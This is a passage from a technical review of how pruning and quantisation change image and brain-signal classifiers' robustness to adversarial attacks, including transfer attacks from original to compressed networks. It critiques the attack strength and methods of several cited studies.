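The effect also appears in much larger networks. When a pretrained Swin Transformer, an image classifier, was fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers, the strongest penalty on whole rows cut accuracy under attack from 38.4 to 8.3 percent, while clean accuracy fell only from 88.9 to 87.5 percent. On a ResNet-18, the pattern held under FGSM, Square Attack and AutoAttack, so it does not depend on one method of attack.

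Most of these experiments compare unpruned networks that would be easy to prune with unpruned networks that would not. The paper's direct pruning tests start from adversarially trained networks. There is good reason to expect the findings to carry over to some extent to ordinary pruned networks, since removing the smallest rows leaves the largest row, and hence ‖W‖∞, unchanged. But removing a unit also deletes the next layer's weights on that unit's output, which can lower the next layer's norm. The theory does not show which effect matters more in an ordinary pruned network.

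At very low strength, an ordinary row penalty slightly raised a ResNet-18's robustness, apparently because it shrank the weights overall. At higher strength, the harm from the concentration outweighed this benefit and robustness fell.

### Early gains and losses

Guo and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest individual weights and retrained the model after each round. They attacked the pruned models directly with FGSM, a variant with a random first step, DeepFool and C&W. Linear classifiers became more robust to FGSM but not to Euclidean attacks. For handwritten 1s and 7s, the average change DeepFool needed to fool the classifier fell slightly after the first round, from 2.010 to 2.001. Deep networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 became more robust to both kinds of attack until they were too sparse.

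The gains under C&W are the most convincing, because a saturated softmax cannot explain them. But Guo and colleagues did not use PGD, and they note that DeepFool's later iterations had little effect on some of the inputs their CIFAR-10 ResNets resisted, which may be a sign of gradient masking.

They also tested two extremely sparse digit classifiers from earlier work. The first, which had lost 98.2 percent of its weights, was more robust than the original to FGSM, with an accuracy of 38.2 percent compared with 26.6, but less robust to DeepFool, which could fool it with a smaller average change (1.11 instead of 1.39). The second had lost 99.1 percent of its weights and did worse against both attacks.

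In *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, Jordao and Pedrini (2021) removed filters and whole layers instead. After they removed a tenth of a ResNet56's filters and fine-tuned the network on normal CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy under direct FGSM rose from 21.60 to 25.28 percent. Four other rules for choosing the filters gave similar gains of 3.00 to 4.29 points. MobileNetV2 gained only 0.64 points, and VGG16 lost 2.21 points. Jordao and Pedrini still count VGG16 as a success on average because their average also includes accuracy on clean images and on images with a blacked-out square.

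Their only gradient attack was FGSM, with a budget of 8/255. Gupta and Ajanthan's uncompressed ResNet-18 had zero accuracy under PGD at that budget, so a rise in accuracy from 22 to 25 percent under FGSM may only mean that a weak attack failed on a few more images.

It is also unclear whether pruning caused the gain. Jordao and Pedrini trained networks with the pruned architecture from random weights, using two different training lengths. These networks gained 1.64 and 3.64 points over the original, compared with 3.68 for the pruned and fine-tuned network. The better of the two was therefore about as robust to FGSM as the pruned network, and changing the training length alone made a two-point difference.

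Retraining does not fully explain the gain in robustness either. Jordao and Pedrini removed one filter at a time without fine-tuning. For about 80 percent of the filters, removal improved accuracy under FGSM and reduced clean accuracy by at most one percentage point. They counted any improvement, however small. The share fell to 8 percent when they allowed no loss of clean accuracy.

Luyu Wang, Gavin Ding and colleagues found the opposite in the 2018 preprint *Adversarial robustness of pruned neural networks*. Pavlitska and colleagues report that the pruned networks kept their clean accuracy but did worse than the originals under FGSM, and that neither kind withstood PGD. Wang and Ding's group suspected that pruning had removed capacity needed for robustness. The preprint remained unpublished because its experimental evidence was too weak. Its PGD result is still a useful warning, because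 differences under FGSM have little practical value when both networks fail completely under PGD.

### The 2023 benchmark

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) concluded that pruning neither helps nor harms robustness. They removed 10 to 50 percent of the filters from four image classifiers, fine-tuned the pruned models and tested them with seven attacks. Most accuracies under attack changed by about one percentage point.

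However, Vora and colleagues computed the benchmark's adversarial inputs on unpruned networks and then fed them to the pruned ones. These are transfer attacks, so the benchmark does not show how pruning affects robustness to direct attacks.

The attacks were also poorly suited to detecting a difference. The perturbation budgets were 0.2 for FGSM and 0.3 for PGD, roughly six and ten times the usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. PGD reduced the accuracy of all four unpruned networks on CIFAR-10 to below 8 percent, which is worse than the 10 percent expected from random guessing, so pruning could hardly reduce it further. C&W was much weaker, running for only ten iterations and leaving the unpruned networks with 67 to 72 percent accuracy.

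Pruning did change a few results. With one rule for choosing filters, removing 10 percent of them raised DenseNet121's accuracy on the PGD inputs from 7.1 to 18.4 percent. The gain disappeared when 20 percent were removed, so it looks more like chance variation in one training run than an effect of pruning.

### Retraining and networks of equal size

Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, provide a better test because they computed the attacks, including PGD, on each pruned network itself. They removed filters from ResNets of five depths and retrained the networks on product photographs of office objects. Their stronger PGD attack had a budget of 0.004, about 1/255.

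They also pruned four larger networks to the size of an unpruned ResNet-18. An engineer with a fixed amount of memory needs this comparison because the large original won't fit. All the networks in the table have 11.19 million parameters.

| Starting network | Parameters removed (%) | Starting learning rate | Clean accuracy (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unpruned | 0 | 0.0001 | 89.32 | 34.52 | 1.78 |
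| ResNet-34 | 47 | 0.001 | 85.41 | 58.01 | 32.38 |
| ResNet-50 | 53 | 0.0001 | 87.90 | 32.38 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-101 | 74 | 0.001 | 86.12 | 49.82 | 17.44 |
| ResNet-152 | 81 | 0.0001 | 82.56 | 29.54 | 0.00 |

Two of the pruned networks are far more robust than the small unpruned one, and two are slightly less robust. The difference matches the learning rate exactly, but not the original network's depth or the amount of pruning. Shen and colleagues retrained the two more robust networks, the pruned ResNet-34 and ResNet-101, with a starting rate ten times as high as for the other two. The pruned ResNet-18 also had the higher rate, and its robustness under PGD rose from 1.78 to 11.73 percent.

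Shen and colleagues suggest that ResNet-152 failed to benefit because it was so large and lost so many parameters. The learning rate is at least as plausible an explanation, since Barsbey and colleagues found that raising it at first made networks more robust to L∞ attacks, even without pruning. Retraining the unpruned networks at the higher rate would distinguish between the two explanations, but Shen and colleagues do not report doing so.

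Comparing different amounts of pruning within one family avoids this problem because the recipe stays the same. Removing 45, 74 and 89 percent of ResNet-101's parameters left it with 27.76, 17.44 and 0.71 percent accuracy under PGD. Clean accuracy fell much less, from 90.04 to 86.12 and then 72.95 percent. ResNet-50 shows the same trend under FGSM. Although the test set has only about 280 images, these differences are too large to be sampling noise.

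Results under stronger attacks give little reason to expect that moderate pruning itself improves robustness. Rehman and Shafique found practically no change under direct PGD after removing half the weights of their brain-signal network. When the ResNet-50 lost 10 percent of its parameters and was retrained at the original's learning rate, its accuracy under PGD rose only from 0 to 1.78 percent, or five images.

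Pruning percentages for single weights and for filters are hard to compare. Removing half the filters in every layer deletes about three quarters of the weights in most layers, because each layer loses half its inputs as well as half its outputs. Guo's digit classifiers also had far more spare weights than a network that must recognise 31 kinds of office object. There is therefore no general safe level of pruning. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how much pruning is safe, because Guo and colleagues found that robustness can drop sharply while clean accuracy still looks competitive. They recommend measuring robustness during pruning.

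## What quantisation does to robustness

Quantisation usually rounds the activations as well as the weights, so it affects attacks in a more complicated way than pruning does. Pavlitska and colleagues found that studies without adversarial training disagree about whether quantisation helps or harms robustness. Gradient masking explains part of the disagreement, and rounding itself explains some of the rest, because it can either remove or enlarge a small adversarial change.

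### How rounding removes or enlarges a change

Suppose a layer rounds its activations to the nearest multiple of 0.1. If an attack raises an activation from 0.540 to 0.545, the next layer receives 0.5 in both cases and the attack has no effect. But if the activation started at 0.549, the same increase takes it to 0.554, and the next layer receives 0.6 instead of 0.5, a change twenty times as large as the original increase.

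If activations were spread evenly across a grid with steps of 0.1, a change of 0.005 would cross a rounding boundary 5 percent of the time. Each crossing changes the rounded value by 0.1, so the average change would be 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, the same as without rounding. An attacker can exceed this average by searching for a perturbation that pushes many activations across a boundary in the harmful direction.

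These jumps can build up over several layers. Suppose the activation that jumped from 0.5 to 0.6 feeds a second unit through a weight of 1.6. The second unit's sum rises from 0.80 to 0.96, or from 0.8 to 1.0 after rounding. A third unit with the same weight then goes from 1.28 to 1.60, or from 1.3 to 1.6 after rounding. The original change of 0.005 has grown to 0.3, compared with 0.013 without rounding. With a weight of 0.4, however, the second unit's sums would be 0.20 and 0.24, which both round to 0.2, so the attack's effect would end there.

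### Small and large perturbations

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured both effects in a Wide ResNet, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They took 128 images and their adversarial versions and compared the activations A and A_adv after the first convolutional layer:

D = ‖A − A_adv‖₂ / ‖A‖₂

Rounding the activations to 3 bits reduced this distance when the perturbation budget was small, but increased it when the budget exceeded about 3/255. Rounding could probably reduce the distance because many activations lie close to zero. The network clips activations to between 0 and 6, so a 3-bit grid has steps of about 0.86 and rounds everything below 0.43 to zero.

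In a second network, VGG-16, the distance grew from layer to layer, and grew faster with fewer bits. A perturbation that is small at the input can therefore become large enough in the later layers for rounding to increase it further.

Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, saw a similar pattern in accuracy. Their 2-bit and 4-bit versions of a ResNet-34 classified more ImageNet pictures correctly than the original under weak attacks, but their accuracy fell more steeply as the attacks grew stronger. Masking may account for some of the advantage, since Guesmi and colleagues attribute it partly to distorted gradients. In another test, under PGD with a budget of 0.03, accuracy was 3.21 percent for the original network, 8.32 percent for one quantised after training and 52.64 percent for one with quantisation-aware training. None of the three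 had adversarial training. The 52.64 percent figure should be checked by rescaling the network's logits, because Gupta and Ajanthan's binary VGG-16 looked even more robust until they did this.

### Defensive quantisation

To remedy this, Lin, Gan and Han propose keeping perturbations small enough for rounding to remove them. They limit each layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can enlarge a change to its input. The constants of successive layers multiply, like the layer norms in the argument for pruning. If none is above 1, the change can grow only through the jumps that rounding adds.

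For Euclidean length, the constant is the largest singular value of the layer's weight matrix W. Calculating it at every training step would take too long, so Lin, Gan and Han add a penalty to the training loss instead:

loss = cross-entropy + (β/2) · Σ_l ‖W_lᵀW_l − I‖²

I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when all the singular values equal 1, so training pushes them towards 1.

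The table gives the Wide ResNet's accuracy in percent, with and without the penalty (β = 0.001). The attack is direct FGSM with a budget of 8/255, and only the activations are quantised.

| Activation bits | Clean, no penalty | FGSM, no penalty | Clean, with penalty | FGSM, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8 | 39.3 | 95.9 | 49.1 |
| 5 | 94.7 | 30.2 | 95.8 | 51.8 |
| 4 | 93.9 | 19.0 | 95.8 | 49.8 |
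| 3 | 92.8 | 14.1 | 95.6 | 51.3 |
| 2 | 84.9 | 8.5 | 95.6 | 50.4 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 9.0 | 95.8 | 51.3 |

Without the penalty, quantising activations to 5 bits barely reduced clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack by 9.1 points. VGG-16 lost 25.3 points under attack at the same precision. As with pruning, measuring only clean accuracy would miss this loss.

Most of the improvement in accuracy under attack came from the penalty, which raised the full-precision network's accuracy by 9.8 points. Quantisation added a further 0.7 to 2.7 points.

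The defence helped much less against stronger attacks. Under PGD at 8/255, the undefended full-precision network had 1 percent accuracy and a defended network with 1-bit activations had 4 percent. At 2/255, the figures were 56 and 62 percent. In Lin, Gan and Han's CIFAR-10 experiments with ordinary training, the defence reduced robustness to transfer attacks, although they say that it improves it. When they computed PGD inputs on a separate VGG-16 with a budget of 8/255, the defended network classified 50 percent correctly and the undefended one 64 percent.

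### Rounding the weights

Rounding only the weights creates no jumps. It changes a layer's response to a perturbation δ by ΔWδ, where ΔW contains the rounding errors, so the effect depends on how much ΔW can enlarge δ. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (Song, Fallon and Li, 2020) and *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) both measure this with the norm of ΔW, treating a norm above 1 as a large loss and a norm below 1 as a small one.

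This threshold is of limited use because whether ΔW counts as large depends on the norm. In a layer with 784 inputs, 1,000 units and a rounding step of 0.01, rounding moves each weight by 0.0025 on average, so the absolute values in each row of ΔW sum to about 2, which is large. But if the errors are independent, the largest singular value of ΔW is only about 0.17, which is small. Comparing ΔW with W is more informative. If the weights average 0.05 in absolute value, the corresponding row sums for W are about 39, so rounding can change the worst-case response by only about 5 percent.

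In the few available experiments, rounding the weights offers little protection. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) cites an earlier finding that rounding does not hinder direct attacks, because the attacker can still move the logits about as much as in the original network. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Gorsline's group found in 2019 that rounding the weights of small networks made no difference once the attack exceeded a certain strength.

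### Precision and range

How a device rounds depends on the position of the binary point as well as the number of bits. In fixed-point arithmetic, a number has B bits, of which F come after the binary point, and a stored integer ā stands for the value 2^(−F)·ā. For a fixed B, more fractional bits give finer steps but a narrower range. For example, an unsigned 8-bit number with six fractional bits has a step of 0.016 and a maximum of about 3.98. With four fractional bits, the step is 0.063 and the maximum is about 15.94.

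Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, write the calculation for one unit in three steps:

x′ = Σ_j w_j x_j + b

x″ = ⌊x′ · 2^(−k)⌋

y = max(0, min(2^N − 1, x″))

The first line is the usual weighted sum plus a constant b. The second loses precision by dropping the last k bits. The third replaces negative numbers with zero and clips large ones to the maximum.

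Unlike rounding, clipping can remove a change much larger than one rounding step. If the maximum is 3.98, a change from 4.5 to 5.5 disappears, even though it spans 64 steps. Clipping also never enlarges the difference between two numbers. But it can remove differences that the network needs for its task. A clipped activation also passes back no gradient, so a network with too narrow a range may look robust because of gradient masking.

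Most experiments leave this question open because they change the precision and keep the range fixed. Lin, Gan and Han clipped activations at 6 for every bit width in their robustness tests. They compared clipping at 1 and at 6 in 4-bit networks, but only for clean accuracy, which was 93.49 percent at 1 and 94.41 percent at 6. With their penalty, the difference almost disappeared.

### Three attacks, three rankings

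The Fraunhofer group tested five kinds of direct attack on networks with 1 to 16 bits for both weights and activations. The table shows the results of three of these attacks on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. C&W and the Boundary Attack both search for the smallest change that fools the network, but C&W uses the logits and the Boundary Attack uses only the predicted class. C&W fooled every network on at least 99.9 percent of images and the Boundary Attack on at least 92 percent, so the useful measure for both is the average Euclidean size of the change.

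| Bits | Accuracy under FGSM (%) | Change needed by C&W | Change needed by Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (original) | 11.9 | 0.111 | 2.387 |
| 16 | 36.7 | 0.112 | 2.803 |
| 12 | 30.8 | 0.102 | 3.128 |
| 8 | 29.9 | 0.155 | 2.904 |
| 4 | 29.2 | 0.249 | 2.859 |
| 2 | 20.6 | 0.360 | 2.603 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 0.822 | 2.816 |

Rounding cannot explain why the 16-bit network looks the most robust under FGSM. Its activations lie between 0 and 1 on a grid with steps of about 0.000015, far too fine to remove a perturbation of useful size. C&W also fools it with a change as small as the one that fools the original network. The gain under FGSM may instead come from clipping activations to that range, or from chance differences in training, since the researchers trained every network from scratch.

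The C&W attack needed to change the input seven times as much to fool the 1-bit network as to fool the original. Some of this resistance may be real, but the attack ran for only 25 steps at a time and had difficulty converging at low precision, so smaller successful changes probably exist.

The Boundary Attack uses no gradients and so avoids masking, but it ran for only 12 iterations. The image changes it found for the original network were more than 20 times as large as those found by C&W, so it had not come close to the smallest change that would fool the network. On MNIST, it needed smaller changes for five of the six quantised networks than for the original. The averages also leave out images that the attack had distorted beyond recognition, which happened only with quantised networks. For the 1-bit ResNet-20, they leave out about 280 images in 3,000.

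The Fraunhofer group concludes that quantisation provides some protection against direct attacks. The C&W results weakly support this for 1 to 4 bits, but the effect is small at 8 bits. Shen and colleagues judged 8-bit post-training quantisation more reliable than pruning. However, their software could not calculate gradients for the quantised networks, so they could use only three of their seven attacks, which did not include FGSM or PGD.

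### Adversarial patches

The rounding in quantisation is a poor defence against adversarial patches because the changes they make are so large. A patch is a small, visible region that the attacker can change as much as they like. For example, someone trying to get past a security camera could print one and wear it on a shirt.

Guesmi and colleagues computed adversarial patches on 32-bit networks and tested them on quantised versions. On ImageNet, patches of three sizes succeeded 96 to 100 percent of the time against the original ResNets and 50 to 66 percent of the time against the 2-bit versions. On CIFAR-10, the success rate at 2 bits stayed above 70 percent in most cases, but one type of patch succeeded only 48.9 percent of the time against VGG-16.

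Quantisation therefore reduced the success rate considerably but did not make the networks safe. These were transfer attacks, and an attacker who computed the patch on the 2-bit network itself would probably succeed more often.

### Coarse inputs in weightless networks

Rounding works better as a defence when its steps are large compared with the attacker's changes. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, studied classifiers that store patterns in lookup tables and have no weights to quantise. These classifiers first compare each pixel with a few thresholds, so an attack has no effect unless it pushes at least one pixel across a threshold. The study therefore concerns the coarseness of the inputs rather than the rounding of weights.

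With one threshold per pixel, an attack that searched for useful threshold crossings fooled the classifier on 62 percent of MNIST digits. The success rate rose to 75.5, 90 and 95 percent with two, four and six thresholds. Clean accuracy stayed between 94.5 and 95 percent, so the coarse encoding barely reduced accuracy on this simple dataset.

Robustness depends on the positions of the thresholds as well as their number. One variant of the classifier clusters six thresholds around each pixel's usual value, so a small change can cross several at once. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel reduced its accuracy from 95.2 to 10.1 percent. With evenly spaced thresholds, the same noise did not measurably reduce accuracy.

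### Does robustness rise steadily with the number of bits?

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) proved in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* that a network's robustness need not steadily rise or fall as the number of bits increases. This is because rounding can raise a value at one precision and lower it at another. For example, 5/16, or 0.3125, rounds to 0.5 with one fractional bit, 0.25 with two and 0.375 with three. If this is the score of one class and a rival class scores 0.3, the first class wins with one or three bits but loses with two. Giacobbe and colleagues built a small network in which the same kind of error makes the two-bit version vulnerable around a certain input, while the one-bit and three-bit versions are robust there. Around another input, only the two-bit version is robust.

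They also tested a digit classifier with 890 neurons at 6 to 10 bits, always with four bits before the binary point. They translated the device's integer arithmetic into a logical formula and, instead of running an attack, had a solver search for any adversarial input within a budget of only one or two grey levels out of 255. If the solver finds none, none exists, so the robust accuracy is exact. The table covers the 244 images for which every check finished in time.

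| Bits | Clean accuracy (%) | Exact robust accuracy (%) | Correct but vulnerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4 | 69.7 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 91.8 | 86.5 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 88.9 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 94.3 | 91.4 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 95.5 | 91.4 | 4.1 |
| Original | 94.7 | 91.4 | 3.3 |

Robust accuracy falls at low precision mainly because clean accuracy falls. The share of images that a network classifies correctly but an attacker could make it misclassify shows no trend with precision, and the differences amount to a handful of images. Individual images do not follow the averages either, as some were safe at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10.

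The exact results also show that an iterative version of FGSM missed about a tenth of the vulnerable images at 7 bits but none at 10 bits. This fits the explanation that coarse activations make gradients less useful.

*QEBVerif* (2022) found a clearer difference between 4 and 8 bits. It compared two versions of a digit classifier with one hidden layer on 30 images, at three perturbation budgets from 3 to 7 grey levels. The 8-bit version stayed consistently robust as the budget grew, while the 4-bit version became less and less so. Their clean accuracies were 96.77 and 96.38 percent, so lost accuracy cannot explain the gap. The paper suggests that coarse rounding enlarges the perturbation, which is consistent with the measurements by Lin, Gan and Han. One small network cannot establish a general rule, and the counterexample from Giacobbe and colleagues shows that any such rule would have exceptions.

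*QEBVerif* is mainly a tool for proving limits on how far a quantised network's output can differ from the original's for any input within the perturbation budget. These limits can extend a proof of the original's robustness to the quantised network. For example, if the correct class leads by at least 1.0 in the original under every permitted perturbation, and no logit differs by more than 0.4 between the networks, the correct class still leads by at least 0.2 after quantisation.

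Without such a limit, a proof that the original network is robust does not cover the quantised network on the device. In a test by Giacobbe and colleagues, a quarter of the images passed the robustness check on the original network but failed it on the 6-bit version. At 10 bits, one image in 244 did.

Checking the quantised network directly takes much longer. The median time per image in those tests rose from 18 minutes at 6 bits to almost 9 hours at 10. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard in general, whereas verifying a network with exact real arithmetic is NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe to be easier. Their proof uses numbers that are enormously many bits long, so it does not explain why 8-bit networks are difficult. In practice, rounding is an obstacle because it turns each activation function into a staircase with a very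 large number of steps, while standard verifiers rely on functions made of a few straight pieces. Henzinger and colleagues made the solver up to a thousand times faster, but the networks such methods can check are still far smaller than an ordinary image classifier. For a network the size of the alarm company's, the practical option is to run strong direct attacks at the exact precision and range the camera will use.

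## Why attacks computed on the original network may fail on the compressed one

An attack computed on the original network also works on the compressed one if the two respond similarly to small changes in the input. In the available experiments, this depends more on whether engineers started from the trained original or trained the small network separately than on how many weights or bits they removed.

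### A single linear score

Take a score that is a weighted sum of four inputs, with the weights

w = (0.8, −0.6, 0.3, −0.1)

An attacker who wants to raise the score adds ε·sign(w), which increases the first and third inputs by ε and decreases the other two by ε. The score rises by 1.80ε, the largest increase possible within the budget. The table shows the effect of the same change on three compressed versions.

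| Version | Weights | Rise from the transferred attack | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.8, −0.6, 0.3, −0.1) | 1.80ε | 1.80ε |
| Pruned to two weights | (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) | 1.40ε | 1.40ε |
| Rounded in steps of 0.5 | (1.0, −0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2.00ε | 2.00ε |
| Hashed into two groups | (0.25, −0.35, −0.25, −0.35) | 0.70ε | 1.20ε |

Pruning makes this score less sensitive and rounding makes it more sensitive, but in both cases the transferred attack is still the worst possible one because neither reverses the sign of a weight. Pruning keeps a weight or sets it to zero, and rounding to a grid that includes zero cannot move a weight past zero.

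Hashing can. In this example the first and third inputs share the value 0.25 with opposite signs, and the second and fourth share −0.35. These are the closest possible values to the original weights under that grouping, but the third weight has still gone from 0.3 to −0.25. The attacker increases the third input, which now lowers the score. For any compressed weights v, the transferred attack raises the score by

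ε · ( Σ_i |v_i| − 2 · Σ_flipped |v_i| )

where the second sum covers only the weights whose sign has flipped. For the hashed score this gives 1.20ε − 0.50ε = 0.70ε. Each flipped weight counts twice because the attacker loses its contribution and then pushes the score the wrong way by the same amount. A real hashed network learns its own values, so it has even less reason to keep the original's signs.

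### How several layers can flip a sign

In a deep network the attacker follows the input gradient, and each entry of the gradient adds up many paths from a pixel to the output. With one hidden layer, the derivative of a score z with respect to pixel i is

∂z/∂x_i = Σ_j u_j · f′_j · w_ji

Here w_ji is the weight from the pixel to hidden unit j, and u_j is the weight from that unit to the score. The slope f′_j is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it outputs zero.

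Suppose a pixel feeds two active units through weights of 0.2 and 0.5, and the units feed the score through weights of 0.9 and −0.3. The derivative of the score with respect to the pixel is 0.18 − 0.15 = 0.03, so an attacker who wants to raise the score brightens the pixel. Pruning every weight with magnitude below 0.25 removes the first path and leaves a derivative of −0.15. Rounding all four weights to the nearest multiple of 0.5 also removes the first path and leaves 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25. In both cases the derivative becomes negative even though no weight has changed sign, so brightening the pixel lowers the compressed network's score.

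Compression can also switch units on or off. If a hidden unit's sum moves from 0.02 to −0.01, every path through it disappears from the gradient. Fine-tuning adds to the differences because it changes the surviving weights and can reverse the sign of some.

A derivative close to zero, like the 0.03 in this example, flips most easily. It also matters least, since the pixel has little effect on the score either way. Counting flipped signs therefore exaggerates the damage to an attack. Researchers usually compare the two gradients, g for the original and h for the compressed network, by the cosine of the angle between them:

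cos(g, h) = Σ_i g_i h_i / (‖g‖₂ · ‖h‖₂)

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a small attack of Euclidean length r, moving the image along h raises the compressed network's loss by r·‖h‖₂, the largest possible increase. Moving it along g instead raises the loss by r·‖h‖₂·cos(g, h). At a cosine of 0.9, the transferred attack is therefore 90 percent as effective as the direct one.

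*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* identifies two further influences: how sensitive the target network is, and how irregular the loss of the attacker's own network is. A target with large input gradients is easy to fool with almost any attack. If the attacker's loss surface is irregular, an attack can end at a peak that exists only in that network, so simpler networks tend to produce attacks that transfer better. Tests on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware supported these findings.

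### From one network to its compressed copy

Zhao and colleagues tested transfer with two small classifiers. LeNet5 has 431,000 weights and classifies 99.36 percent of MNIST digits correctly, while CifarNet has 1.3 million weights and an accuracy of 85.93 percent on CIFAR-10. The three attacks were DeepFool, an iterative version of FGSM, and a variant of iterative FGSM that uses the size of the gradient as well as its sign. They chose attacks that transfer poorly to find a lower limit on transfer. DeepFool inputs made for one LeNet5 seldom worked even on another LeNet5 trained from different starting weights.

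Attacks mostly transferred between an original network and its compressed copies. Moderate pruning made little difference in either direction. Attacks computed on the original were slightly less effective on copies pruned to near the sparsity at which clean accuracy began to fall. Attacks computed on extremely sparse copies no longer worked on the original, but those copies had also lost much of their clean accuracy, so few engineers would use them. These detailed results contradict the statement in the paper's conclusion that attacks from heavily pruned networks work well on the original.

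Slight pruning may help an attacker. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it smooths the network by removing weights with little influence, so the gradient follows features that the original also uses. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a language model, where attacks computed on a moderately pruned copy sometimes transferred better than those computed on the full copy, but heavy pruning made them much weaker.

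Quantisation made almost no difference to transfer above 8 bits. At 4 bits, attacks transferred somewhat less well in both directions between the original and quantised networks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the loss of integer bits, which makes the network clip more values. Several weights may then share the maximum value, and an attacker who sees only the quantised network cannot tell which of them was largest in the original.

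The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not separate the effect of range from that of precision. The 8-bit networks had two integer and six fractional bits, and the 4-bit networks had one and three, so both range and precision fell. Zhao and colleagues say that cutting fractional bits this far acts much like pruning. Comparing 8-bit networks with one, two and four integer bits would have been more informative, though it would also have changed the precision slightly.

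### Measuring transfer in brain-signal networks

Rehman and Shafique give more exact figures in their September 2026 study. They used recordings of nine people imagining movements, each wearing 22 electrodes sampled 250 times a second. They trained two small convolutional networks, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet, on one recording session and tested them on another, using three random seeds for each network.

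The pruned versions were made by removing the smallest weights across the whole network and then fine-tuning it. The 8-bit versions were made with both post-training quantisation and quantisation-aware training. Both kinds of quantisation were simulated by rounding values to an 8-bit grid but calculating with 32-bit numbers, so that an attacker can still compute gradients with the straight-through estimator. The attack was PGD with 20 steps and five random restarts, applied to the standardised signal. In a pilot test, 50 steps did no more damage than 10.

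The table gives transfer efficiency at a budget of 0.005. A value of 1 would mean that the transfer attack lost no strength.

| Network | Compression | Original → compressed | Compressed → original | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 50% pruned | 0.963 | 0.928 | 0.921 |
| EEGNet | 8-bit, after training | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| EEGNet | 8-bit, quantisation-aware | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
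| ShallowConvNet | 50% pruned | 0.897 | 0.904 | 0.901 |
| ShallowConvNet | 8-bit, after training | 0.979 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Pruning half the weights noticeably changed the gradient's direction and weakened transfer, while 8-bit quantisation had almost no effect on either. With half the weights pruned, transfer attacks were weaker than direct ones for all nine people, on both networks and in both directions between the original and pruned versions. Pruning only 30 percent of EEGNet's weights left the cosine similarity between the original and compressed networks' gradients at 0.990. Fine-tuning alone probably does not explain the difference, because quantisation-aware training also retrains the network and left the cosine at 0.998.

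In the half-pruned EEGNet and the original, 86.1 percent of gradient entries had the same sign. If the other 13.9 percent had been of average size, the attack would have lost about 28 percent of its effect, according to the formula for the linear score. The actual losses were 4 and 7 percent. This suggests that most of the flipped entries were small, although the comparison is rough, because transfer efficiency measures accuracy and PGD recomputes the gradient at each step.

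The loss of transfer is also too small to serve as a defence. The attack computed on the original network left the half-pruned EEGNet's accuracy only about 1.3 points higher than a direct attack did. When the attack was computed on the pruned network and applied to the original, the gap was about 2.5 points.

Attacks transferred better under compression methods with better-aligned gradients, but within a single method, networks with better-aligned gradients did not consistently show better transfer. Rehman and Shafique therefore treat alignment as a clue to the mechanism and do not claim that it causes the difference in transfer.

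To check the simulation against a real device, they also used Nvidia's TensorRT software to export the 8-bit networks from one seed to a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for edge devices. The device and the simulation gave the same prediction for 97 to 98 percent of EEGNet's recordings and about 95 percent of ShallowConvNet's, with or without an attack. Accuracy under attack differed by 0.19 points for EEGNet and 0.54 for ShallowConvNet. That is close enough to support the general finding, but not to distinguish a transfer efficiency of 0.994 from 1, which is a difference of only 0.2 points for EEGNet.

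TensorRT ran some operations in 32 bits, so the networks on the device were only partly 8-bit. EEGNet took 2.09 times as long to run as before, while ShallowConvNet became 26 percent faster. Rehman and Shafique did not run the pruned networks on the device. Their findings come from one dataset and two small networks, and they do not claim that they extend to filter pruning, other quantisation schemes or physical attacks.

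### Attacks that stop at the boundary

How well an attack transfers also depends on how far it pushes the image past the boundary between classes. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that fools the original network, so it stops almost as soon as the prediction changes. A slight shift in the boundary can then put the image back on the correct side. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* therefore studies attacks that use the largest change allowed to make the network as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

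In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) quantised three small, already trained networks for microcontrollers and tested them with attacks computed on the 32-bit originals. The table shows the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network in percent. Without an attack, all three versions of this network were between 87.5 and 88.3 percent accurate. The last column is calculated from the total change to the image.

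| Attack computed on the original | Original | 16-bit | 8-bit | Average change per colour value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 6.6 | 46.1 | 78.4 | 0.0010 |
| C&W, Euclidean | 0.0 | 34.2 | 75.7 | 0.0010 |
| Boundary Attack | 7.7 | 63.1 | 69.7 | 0.0027 |
| AutoAttack | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 0.0030 |
| C&W, L∞ | 0.0 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 0.0044 |

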